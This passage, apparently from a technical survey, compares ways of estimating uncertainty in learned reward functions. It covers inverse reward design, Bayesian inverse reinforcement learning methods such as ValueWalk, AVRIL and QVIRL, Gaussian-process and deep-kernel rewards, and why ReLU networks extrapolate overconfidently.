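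In the easy conditions, the robot had either an indicator for each terrain, including lava, or two sensors that agreed in training and disagreed about lava. The inferring robots entered lava less often in both conditions. The authors acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, since a designer who never thought of lava is unlikely to have built an indicator for it.

In the harder conditions, the robot has no indicator of which terrain it is on. It receives only 50-dimensional observations, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The proxy reward is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 sampled observations of the known terrains. In the classifier condition, she trains a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, then assigns the rewards to its labels.

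With raw observations, the inferring robots did about as well as in the easy conditions, even though no feature stood for lava and nobody chose the 50 measurements with lava in mind. This is probably because the average observations of the three training terrains span at most three of the 50 directions, and the average observation of lava almost certainly lies partly outside them. Except through noise in individual cells, behaviour on the training maps doesn't constrain the weights in the other directions. So rewards that penalize lava remain about as plausible as the one the designer stated.

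The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier gives each lava cell one of three wrong labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one cell as the target, which attracts a robot that follows the proxy literally. Inference is also harder because the robot's evidence is now behaviour planned on the labels, which are a non-linear function of the observations, while the candidate rewards are linear in them. The robot has to find linear rewards that reproduce this behaviour and also work out how much those rewards disagree about lava.

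Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that linear rewards are a key limitation and that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their own illustrations show how badly this can fail in the case mentioned earlier, where the robot sees terrain as red, green and blue values. The target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so with pure colours a linear reward must give the target the sum of the rewards for lava and grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Every candidate reward that gets the familiar terrains right therefore rates lava above the target, and exact inference would make the robot certain that lava is better.

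The authors also point out that their model of the designer's mistakes is simple. It leaves out systematic errors, such as always forgetting the same kind of hazard, and they had not yet tested it with human designers.

### What one stated reward leaves open

A posterior that stays wide where evidence is missing may be too wide to be useful. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Active Inverse Reward Design* with Alice, who wants a program to buy her cheap flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. In training, the best option is a nonstop daytime flight for $7. Alice tunes the reward until the program picks it, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. Her reward shows that the $7 flight was the best one on offer, but not how much extra she would pay to avoid an overnight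 flight. A human assistant who knew only that she dislikes layovers couldn't work that out either.

Their remedy is to ask Alice more questions. She repeatedly chooses from a small set of reward functions, and the program selects each set to be as informative as possible. Some sets contain only rewards that lead to mediocre flights, and her choices from these reveal preferences that her favourite flight could never show. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of five proxies can give only five answers, but if she compares them in pairs, she reveals one of 120 possible rankings.

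Mindermann and colleagues usually worked with a million candidate rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. They found that well-chosen queries led to much better decisions in new environments than inverse reward design alone, which in their words "remains too uncertain to generalize well". This mostly supports the view, since the posterior was wide where evidence was thin and narrowed when relevant evidence arrived. They also recovered a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms by asking only about linear rewards, so designers can replace the linear hypothesis space used in Lavaland. But they simulated the human answers with the same likelihood that the program used to interpret them.

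### A slow sampler and an overconfident shortcut

The other half of the view concerns computation. A crude approximation can produce overconfidence by itself, as the two-sensor example showed. The clearest evidence that this happens with learned rewards comes from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

The oldest approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its true posterior probability. It is slow because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on the optimal values $Q^*$, so the original algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every reward it proposes. Chan and van der Schaar note that solving one such problem can take hours when it requires a neural network, and the walk may need thousands of steps.

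Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a method called ValueWalk, which proposes values and works backwards to the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $s'$ is the next state. If an action has a value of 8.5 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 10, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ its immediate reward must be $8.5 - 0.9 \times 10 = -0.5$, which can be calculated without planning. In a grid world with 144 states, the time per effectively independent sample fell from 246 seconds with the original algorithm to 0.77 seconds.

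ValueWalk's results in a 3×3 grid world illustrate a faithful posterior. The start and the goal are two corners of the grid, and a hazard worth −30 lies between them. The demonstrator never enters the hazard, yet the posterior for its reward concentrates near the true value. The shortest route to the goal runs through the hazard, so a demonstrator who consistently walks around it gives evidence that it is bad. Demonstrations can therefore provide evidence about a state they never visit, provided the learner knows how the environment works and can tell which routes the demonstrator passed up.

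The goal's reward remains ambiguous even though the demonstrator always reaches the goal. Its true value is 10, but the posterior also allows mildly negative values because reaching the goal ends the episode. The demonstrator may like the goal or may just want to leave an unpleasant place. Accordingly, the goal's reward is negative only in samples where other rewards are negative too.

The shortcut that Bajgar and colleagues compare with is Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), the method that Chan and van der Schaar introduced. It has practical advantages. It learns from recorded behaviour alone, so its authors could apply it to intensive-care records, and on standard control tasks it trains in 1 to 5 minutes, where ValueWalk needs 2 to 19 hours. One network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reward in each state, and a second outputs a single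 estimate of the values. For each step in the demonstrations, training maximises

$$\log P(a \mid s) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;+\; \lambda \log q(\delta)$$

The first term trains the value network to predict the demonstrator's action. The second keeps the reward distribution $q$ close to the prior $p$. In the third, $\delta$ is the reward that the value estimates imply for that step, and the coefficient $\lambda$ controls how strongly training ties the two networks together.

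The third term causes the overconfidence. The true posterior has to allow for many value functions, but AVRIL ties the reward to one. Suppose that $\delta = 0$ in some state and that the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the value network held fixed, the sum of the last two terms is largest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 1 - \lambda$. The spread therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the designer chose, and not on how often the demonstrator took the step, because each repetition adds the same terms again. At $\lambda = 0$ the reward distribution equals the prior, and at $\lambda = 1$ the spread shrinks to zero.

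Bajgar and colleagues confirmed this sensitivity in another 3×3 grid world, using a version of AVRIL that they had adapted to use knowledge of the environment. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it fell below 0.001 in eight states, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, the posterior essentially returned to the prior.

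Chan and van der Schaar reported a more encouraging result in their own grid world. AVRIL's map of reward uncertainty looked like the reverse of a map of where the demonstrator had been, with unvisited states more uncertain than visited ones. This doesn't contradict the later results, because a method can rank states correctly by uncertainty and still get the size of that uncertainty wrong. A system that weighs the harm of a mistake against the effort of asking a question needs the size too. In that experiment, AVRIL also stored a separate mean and spread for each state, so learning about one state couldn't directly change the spread for another.

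### A faster method that keeps the spread

Bajgar and colleagues later developed Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL) to combine AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's accuracy. Like AVRIL, it uses variational inference, but it learns a distribution over the values instead of a single estimate and derives the rewards from that distribution.

A network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and standard deviation for $Q^*$, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. A kernel then compares embeddings to determine how strongly the errors in any two values go together. The formula for the reward contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several normal variables isn't itself normal. The authors replace it with a normal distribution with approximately the same mean and variance. When the data contain a single next state, the variance of the reward is

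$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q, V') + \gamma^2 \sigma_{V'}^2$$

where $V'$ is the value of the next state. The middle term matters a great deal. If both values have a standard deviation of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward has a standard deviation of 13.5 when the errors are independent and 3.2 when their correlation is 0.95. An approximation that ignored the correlation would get the spread badly wrong, as happened with the two sensors.

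The test of the posterior used 100 random 8×8 grid worlds. In each, the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps, so the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states. The true rewards were known, so the test could measure how often they fell inside each method's 90% intervals. It did the same for the expert's action probabilities. The last column shows the average log density each method gave to the true reward, so higher numbers are better.

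| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Average log density of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

AVRIL's 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even though Bajgar and colleagues had favored it by choosing the $\lambda$ that best matched the sampled posteriors on separate grid worlds. All three methods used the same prior and the same model of the expert, so AVRIL's poor coverage comes from its approximation.

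The percentages pool all 64 states, but they still set a lower bound on accuracy in the unvisited ones. At worst, QVIRL's intervals would contain the true reward in every visited state, and the 9.9% that missed would all fall on the 39 or more states that the demonstrator never reached. The intervals would still be right for at least 84% of those unvisited states. The same calculation gives at least 82% for ValueWalk.

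Bajgar and colleagues found another sign that the posterior stayed wide in states away from the demonstrations. They evaluated the policy that was best under the true reward on the worst 10% of reward functions in the sampled posterior. On a scale where a random policy earns 0 and this policy earns 100 under the true reward, it averaged −4. It crossed many states that could still be bad under the posterior. A policy chosen for those worst cases using ValueWalk averaged 62, compared with 50 using QVIRL and 14 using AVRIL. QVIRL thus reproduces the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre, and the extremes matter most to a cautious system.

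Good uncertainty estimates also helped the learner choose which demonstrations to request. When each method could pick the starting state for up to 30 further demonstrations, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. The paper suggests that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates didn't update enough to help it pick informative starting states.

### Where the approximation has no training data

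These tests used grid worlds small enough to store separate numbers for every state, so training could compare the posterior with the prior in all 64 states, including unvisited ones. Where the demonstrations gave no information, this comparison returned the posterior's spread to that of the prior.

In larger environments, the network can make the comparison only in the states it trains on. If those are all expert demonstrations, nothing in training determines what standard deviation it outputs elsewhere. This is the reason for the advice mentioned earlier to train on auxiliary states as well. The demonstrations don't show what these states are worth, but the comparison with the prior trains the network to stay uncertain about them. The auxiliary states can come from the learner's own attempts at the task, from recordings of other policies, or from random sampling if the designer has the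 access needed for it.

Auxiliary states give protection only for the kinds of state that someone can collect. A robot that practises on maps without lava will visit many states that the expert avoided, but none of them will contain lava. Bayes' theorem also fixes the balance between evidence and prior in the small grid worlds, but sampling in batches loses that balance, so the designer has to choose a weight for the comparison. The method does scale in other respects. QVIRL averaged 19.7 on the Atari game Pong when learning from raw pixels, against 20.0 for a strong method without a posterior. But that experiment measured game scores and predictions of the expert's moves, so it doesn't show whether the reward intervals were right for unfamiliar screens.

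### Calibration with the true reward inside the model

The main objection to the view is that the test gave every method the correct prior and the correct model of the expert. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from a normal distribution with mean −1 and spread 3, and used that same distribution as every method's prior. They simulated the expert with $\beta = 2$ and gave the methods that value. These are the conditions of the theorem at the start, so an exact posterior had to reach about 90%. ValueWalk's 88.8% confirms that its sampler works, and AVRIL's 52.1% confirms that its approximation doesn't, but the test could not show whether a normal prior or a Boltzmann model describes real people.

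Statisticians use the same logic to check software. In simulation-based calibration, they draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from each draw, compute the posteriors and test whether these average back to the prior. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes this as a generic way to validate an analysis, "at least within the scope of the modeling assumptions". *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) specifies that the model used for fitting has to be the one that generated the data. Even then, according to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), Bayesian inference is in general calibrated when one averages over the prior, not for any single parameter value. Lava has one true reward, and calibration averaged over possible rewards doesn't ensure that a robot predicts that one well.

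A method can also pass such a test without learning anything. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out that simulation-based calibration can't detect an approximate posterior that equals the prior, and calls this a realistic failure. In the grid worlds, a program that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have scored 90% on the rewards. If the spread of 3 is a standard deviation, its average log density would have been −2.52, only slightly worse than the sampler's −2.43. ValueWalk and QVIRL clearly did learn, since their policies earned between 67 and 76 on the scale from random to optimal. But 25 steps of behaviour give little information about most individual rewards, so the coverage figure mainly shows that the methods left those rewards close to a prior that happened to be right.

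Even exact inference would have been overconfident about unvisited states if the prior had been too narrow. For a state without evidence, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 3 gives a 90% interval that extends about 4.9 either side of the mean. If true rewards varied with a standard deviation of 6, that interval would contain them only 59% of the time, making exact inference nearly as overconfident about these states as AVRIL was with the right prior.

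Bajgar and colleagues did test one wrong assumption, about how reliable the expert is. They simulated experts with four levels of reliability and had QVIRL assume each level for each expert. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it was, and overall, slightly underestimating reliability appeared better than overestimating it. However, the experiment measured how much probability QVIRL gave to the best action, not whether its reward intervals still contained the true rewards.

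Defenders of the view can reply that a wrong prior is just a hypothesis space that isn't wide enough. They can treat the spread of the rewards or the reliability of the expert as another unknown, or choose a prior with heavier tails. These changes do help. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a reward of −10 or less a probability of about $10^{-23}$, while a heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution of the same scale gives it 3%. A 3% chance of disaster would affect a cautious planner's decisions. As before, though, we can't tell from the scores for grass and dirt which prior is better.

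Priors that look neutral can exclude the important cases. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), active inverse reward design starts from a uniform distribution because nothing is known yet about the true reward. But the designer still has to choose the range that the distribution covers. If it covers weights between −1 and 1, a weight of −10 has a prior probability of zero, and no later answer can raise it. Faithful inference preserves whatever doubt the prior contained about a novel state, so the designer has to include enough doubt in the prior before anyone knows what that state will be.

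## The view that uncertainty should grow with distance from the data

In a linear model, a designer has to put doubt about novel states into the prior feature by feature. Some researchers prefer a model in which every state starts out uncertain and evidence reduces the uncertainty only nearby. The standard choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of states are jointly normal. A *kernel* $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the rewards of two states with features $x$ and $x'$. The most common kernel is the squared exponential,

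$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* $\ell$ sets how fast it falls.

Suppose people have scored $n$ states, with the scores in a list $y$ and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between every pair of scored states, and let $k_*$ hold those between a new state $x_*$ and each scored one. If the prior mean is 0, the posterior mean and variance at $x_*$ are

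$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\operatorname{Var}[r(x_*)] = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The variance starts at its prior value, $k(x_*, x_*)$, and data can only reduce it. Far from all the scored states, $k_*$ is almost zero, so the variance stays close to its prior value.

The coffee robot from earlier has 100 ratings of cups with one spoon of sugar, each with a noise variance of 1. Together they carry the same information as a single observation with a noise variance of 0.01. With a prior variance of 1, the variance elsewhere is $1 - k^2/1.01$.

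| Spoons | Distance from the data | Variance, $\ell = 1$ | Variance, $\ell = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.095 |

With $\ell = 1$, the ratings add nothing to the robot's prior about four spoons. More ratings of the same cup don't change this, and even infinitely many would leave the variance at two spoons at 0.63. For five spoons, the straight-line model predicted 4.95 ± 0.50, whereas the Gaussian process predicts 0.00 ± 1.00. The mean has also returned to the prior, which causes a separate problem for a planner.

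The strongest argument for this approach is that nobody has to name the missing feature. One example is the robot that sees a yellow target worth 1, green grass worth −0.2, and then red lava. A linear reward on the red, green and blue values that fits the target and the grass must assign lava 1.2. A Gaussian process with $\ell = 1$, given 100 scores for the target and 100 for grass, predicts 0.60 ± 0.80 for lava, which implies a 23% chance that lava is harmful. The Gaussian process has no feature for lava, and its extra uncertainty comes only from the distance between pure red and the two colours in its data.

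*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) adds a decision-theoretic argument. It considers a classifier that will receive inputs from outside its training domain, such as a weather chatbot that users ask about other topics. The training data don't constrain the right answers for those inputs, so the paper looks for the prediction with the best worst-case score. For a broad family of scoring rules, this is a weighted average of the learned prediction and a uniform distribution over the labels, where the weight on the learned prediction is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain. A model therefore needs to estimate how far an input is from its training data, an ability the paper calls *distance awareness*. The worst-case guarantee doesn't carry over to reward models, because rewards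 can be any real number and there is no uniform distribution over the real numbers. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to return to the prior.

### The length scale decides what counts as far

The last column of the coffee table shows how much the robot's confidence depends on $\ell$. At $\ell = 10$, a cup with four spoons counts as close to a cup with one, and the robot is confident about it again. The same happens with grass, dirt and lava. The next table gives the standard deviations for the readings of lava discussed earlier, after 100 scores each for grass and dirt.

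| State | Linear model | Gaussian process, $\ell = 1$ | Gaussian process, $\ell = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, or lava read as dirt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Lava, read as half grass, half dirt | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Lava, read as neither | 0 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Lava, with a third feature of its own | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

With $\ell = 1$, the Gaussian process corrects the linear model's two worst rows. With $\ell = 10$, it no longer corrects them, and it also becomes confident in the last row, where the linear model was properly uncertain. Neither length scale helps when the perception system mistakes lava for dirt, because the distance from the data is then zero.

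Designers rarely set $\ell$ by hand. They usually choose the value that makes the observed scores most probable, by maximising the log marginal likelihood

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term measures fit. The second penalises flexibility, and the penalty is smallest when the kernel treats the scored states as nearly the same. Suppose the coffee robot collects 100 ratings for one spoon and 100 for two, and both sets average 1. These data favour $\ell = 10$ over $\ell = 1$ by about 5 to 1, because a slowly varying function explains equal ratings better. Moving from $\ell = 1$ to $\ell = 10$ changes the prediction for five spoons from 0.01 ± 1.00 to 0.94 ± 0.29. If the user finds five spoons undrinkable, then correctly learning that the reward is smooth between one spoon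 and two has made the robot confidently wrong about five.

A more careful robot would average over both length scales instead of picking the more likely one. If it started with even odds on the two, it would predict 0.79 ± 0.59, which is much better. But more smooth data would shift the odds further towards the long length scale, so this protection would also weaken.

### Gaussian-process rewards learned from people

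*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) applied the idea to demonstrations. Its algorithm, GPIRL, learns from an expert's actions without any observed rewards. It places a Gaussian process over the reward as a function of state features and scores candidate rewards with a Boltzmann-type model of the expert. It then searches for the most probable reward values at a limited set of *inducing points*, together with the most probable kernel. The kernel gives each feature its own weight, so states that differ only in a low-weight feature get similar rewards.

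The tests of GPIRL included new environments. In one test, the reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours, with other colours as distractors, and each learned reward was tested on four more maps with new random object positions. In another, a simulated driver had to go as fast as possible but slow down near police vehicles. GPIRL beat the earlier methods only modestly on the highways where it had learned but by a wide margin on new ones, which is good evidence that it had found the features that mattered. However, the score was the value lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one, so it measured accuracy rather than uncertainty. The new maps also rearranged familiar kinds of object without adding an unfamiliar kind, such as lava.

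GPIRL, as Levine and colleagues ran it, could not have passed a test of whether its uncertainty grew with distance from the data. To make the calculation tractable, they set the variance of the rewards, given the inducing points, to zero, and they used only the posterior mean in new environments. As future work, they suggested that a planner could avoid regions of high variance, or that the system could ask the expert for demonstrations there. Restoring the variance formula would not be enough, because it measures distance from the inducing points, which they chose to include random states as well as states the expert visited. The reward at a random state is inferred, sometimes from very little evidence, but the formula would treat it as known.

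Their kernel also has a penalty that pushes feature weights towards zero to keep the reward simple. If a heat sensor gives the same reading on grass and dirt, the training data contain almost no information about its weight, so the penalty pushes that weight towards zero. If the sensor is ignored, lava that looks like dirt but is hot would be at distance zero from dirt.

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, treat each observed decision as a set of preferences for the action the expert took over each alternative. The probability of each preference depends on the difference in long-run value between the two actions. Their results again concern accuracy. On small numerical problems, they report that their method is more accurate than an established algorithm and less sensitive to the number of observations.

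With demonstrations, distance from the visited states is also an imperfect measure of distance from the evidence. The demonstrator in the ValueWalk experiment revealed that a hazard was bad by consistently walking around it. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, deliberately ignore this kind of information. Their method, which has a Gaussian-process variant, considers only the shape of the reward near the demonstrated path. It can therefore learn from a driver who takes every turn perfectly but picks a poor route, but it learns nothing from the roads the driver did not take.

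Roboticists have made more use of the variance. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fit a Gaussian process to people's comparisons between pairs of robot trajectories. The robot chooses each question to gain as much information as possible, which favours pairs where the model can't predict the person's answer but the person can answer easily. Ten people taught a robot arm a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a score that only the person knew. The reward depended on two features, the speed and angle of the shot. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of further answers, compared with 62% for a linear reward with questions chosen the same way and 62% for a Gaussian process with random questions. Participants rated the resulting shots 6.9 out of 9 for the first method, 3.4 for the linear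 reward and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions.

The linear reward did badly because it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Its best shot always lies at an extreme of speed or angle. The advantage over random questions shows that the variance was informative enough to guide learning. However, the simulated tests drew their trajectories from the training distribution, thinned out for variety, and the user study tested on random questions about the same game. Neither experiment tested whether the variance was right for a kind of shot the robot had never considered.

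Comparisons also leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward to zero at an arbitrary reference point. This doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express, but it does affect the variance. The kernel treats the reward at that point as already observed, so its variance is zero before anyone has answered a question, and the variance for nearby trajectories starts out very small.

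### Distance in which space?

The main objection to this approach is that a kernel measures distance between features, and states with similar features can have very different rewards. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, tested an extreme case called binary world. Every cell of a grid holds a red or a blue dot, and the features of a state are the colours of the dots in the 3×3 block around it. Four blue dots earn a reward of 1, five earn −1, and any other number earns 0. Changing one dot from red to blue can therefore turn the best state into the worst, while a block of nine red dots and a block of nine blue dots, which are as far apart as two states can be, both earn 0.

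Suppose a Gaussian process with length scale $\ell = 2$ is trained on 100 scores, averaging 1, for one state with four blue dots. For the neighbouring state with a fifth blue dot, it predicts 0.87 ± 0.48, which is almost four standard deviations from the true value of −1. A shorter length scale would make the prediction more uncertain, but the model would then need separate data on nearly every pattern. In the tests, GPIRL performed satisfactorily on the binary worlds where it had demonstrations and much worse on new ones.

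Jin and colleagues responded by learning the space as well. Their deep Gaussian process uses one layer of Gaussian processes to map the features into a hidden space and a second layer to compute the reward from that space. States with the same reward formed clear clusters in the hidden space, and the learned reward transferred far better. But the full calculation for new states was computationally demanding, so they used point estimates, and the experiments measured only the quality of the resulting policy.

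Uncertainty based on distance can also cause false alarms. A lawn under unusual light is safe to cross, but its colours are far from the training data. A kernel on colours assigns it the same uncertainty as lava at the same distance, so the robot would ask about it needlessly.

### When a network learns the distances

Few designers would trust a distance computed on raw pixels or words. For images and text, they usually use a *deep kernel*, which passes both inputs through a neural network $h$ and applies an ordinary kernel to the results, $k(h(x), h(x'))$. The network then determines which inputs count as close, so the kernel is vulnerable to feature collapse.

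van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trace it to the training objective. Once the model fits the data, the fit term in the marginal likelihood is roughly constant, and further improvement has to come from the penalty $\log\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert$. The penalty shrinks when the network moves the training points closer together. This is the same pressure that lengthened $\ell$ in the coffee example, except that a network can squeeze some directions and leave others alone. In an illustration with two clusters of points in a plane, an unconstrained network flattened the whole plane onto a single line, and a point from an empty region landed in the middle of a cluster. Levine and colleagues had met a simpler version of the problem, in which the likelihood could grow without limit as the feature weights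 went to zero, and they added a term to the prior to prevent it.

The main remedy is to require that the network roughly preserve distances. A map is *bi-Lipschitz* if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for all pairs of inputs. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps. Most recent methods aim for this with two ingredients. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, and *spectral normalisation* rescales the weights to limit how much a layer can stretch distances. If the part that a layer adds stretches distances by at most $c < 1$, the layer as a whole multiplies them by something between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$.

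These bounds are loose in deep networks. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, a distance may shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold. The argument gives no lower bound once $c$ reaches 1, and in their image experiment van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit to 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy. They acknowledge that the steps that reduce image resolution aren't bi-Lipschitz, and that their uncertainty estimates come without a guarantee. Reversible networks can guarantee the property, but they need much more memory and are hard to train.

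Two well-known methods combine this constraint with a Gaussian process as the last layer: Liu and colleagues' Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) and van Amersfoort and colleagues' Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE). SNGP approximates the Gaussian process by replacing its kernel with a fixed number of random cosine features. It computes the covariance of their weights with the same kind of formula as a linear model trained on comparisons, so it can also become confident far from the data. A cosine doesn't decay with distance from the data, and enough familiar examples can cover every direction the finite set of features has. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 points, but with a million it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty where there were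 data. DUE instead uses inducing points, which keep the kernel intact, and its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both sample sizes.

In the standard test for these methods, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects in ten classes, then show it a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from another dataset. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so random guessing would score 0.5.

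| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Deep kernel without the constraint (SV-DKL) | 0.498 |
| The same with the constraint | 0.959 |
| Ordinary network | 0.932 |
| SNGP | 0.940 |
| DUE | 0.958 |
| Five ordinary networks combined | 0.967 |

The versions that scored 0.498 and 0.959 also used different network architectures, so the constraint alone can't be credited with the difference. The ordinary network, which had the better architecture and no constraint, already scored 0.932. SNGP and DUE scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than that, which is a fairer estimate of what distance awareness adds here. The score also depends only on the ranking of the images, so it doesn't measure whether the uncertainty is the right size.

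A second experiment is closer to reward learning because the models predicted a number. They estimated how much a treatment would change each individual's outcome, which is a difference between two predictions, like the difference in reward between two actions. They could pass some cases to an expert. In a version where the test cases differed from the training cases, DUE's error after passing on half of them was 1.63 when that half was chosen at random and 1.05 when it was the half DUE was least sure about. Its uncertainty therefore helped identify the cases with larger errors. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.74 to 1.19.

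*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer treatment of SNGP, recommends using both distance from the data and the more familiar measure, distance from the decision boundary, to estimate uncertainty. For a reward model, two equally good responses lie at the boundary even when both resemble the training data, while a response unlike that data may lie far from the boundary and still deserve doubt.

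Some work on language reward models also estimates uncertainty without using distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) addresses the same concern, that a policy in training drifts towards responses unlike those the reward model has seen. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the interval between them as the uncertainty. A calibration step called conformal prediction gives the intervals guaranteed coverage, but such guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Quantile regression also does not by itself ensure that the interval widens for an unfamiliar response.

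### Cost and high-dimensional inputs

An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row for each of its $n$ observations, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. Each comparison between two new trajectories adds two rows. This is manageable for 15 questions about mini-golf, but a million comparisons would give a matrix with four trillion entries, which would take about 32 terabytes of memory. Using $m$ inducing points reduces the scaling to $m^2 n$. Ten were enough for DUE on CIFAR-10, where it ran only 3% slower than an ordinary network. However, DUE's features cluster by class, and a reward model for open-ended text may have no such clusters to rely on.

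High-dimensional inputs are a harder problem, because distances between states become nearly equal. Suppose 640 features, as many as DUE's image network produces, vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two familiar states are about 35.8 apart, and nearly all pairs fall between 33 and 39. A novel state that is ordinary in 639 features and has an extreme value of 5 in the last is about 36.1 from a typical familiar state, well within that range. With $\ell = 1$ every state looks novel, including the familiar ones, and with $\ell = 36$ almost every pair has a correlation of around 0.6. Features in real data are correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions, but one unusual feature among many can still barely change the total distance.

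Bıyık and colleagues avoided this by using two to four features per task, but they note that someone still has to design those features because raw trajectories have too many dimensions. A network can learn a compressed set of features instead. One earlier deep-kernel method reduced its features to 25 before applying the Gaussian process, and van Amersfoort and colleagues say this reduction raises the risk of collapse. The network has to discard some information, and only the training states determine which. Training an assistant on temporary files gives the network no incentive to keep the features that distinguish a scanned family letter from a scanned receipt.

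## The view that neural networks can express their own ignorance

A neural reward model normally outputs one number for each state, with no estimate of its uncertainty. Some researchers argue that designers can get this estimate from the network without choosing a kernel. Designers can either keep a probability distribution over some of the network's weights, or train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ.

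### Straight lines far from the data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is flat up to a threshold and a straight line after it. The network's output can bend only where a unit crosses its threshold, and there are finitely many units, so the output consists of finitely many linear pieces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that an input multiplied by ever larger factors eventually enters one of these pieces and stays there, so the output follows a straight line from then on.

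Suppose the coffee robot has a small ReLU network and ratings for cups with up to three spoons of sugar. It learns the reward

$$r(x) = \max(0, x) - 0.8\,\max(0, x - 1)$$

so the first spoon is worth 1 and each later spoon 0.2. This can fit the ratings better than a single straight line through zero, but nothing bends the function after one spoon. At 50 spoons it predicts 10.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user would then prefer that cup to black coffee, which has a reward of 0, with a probability of 0.99998.

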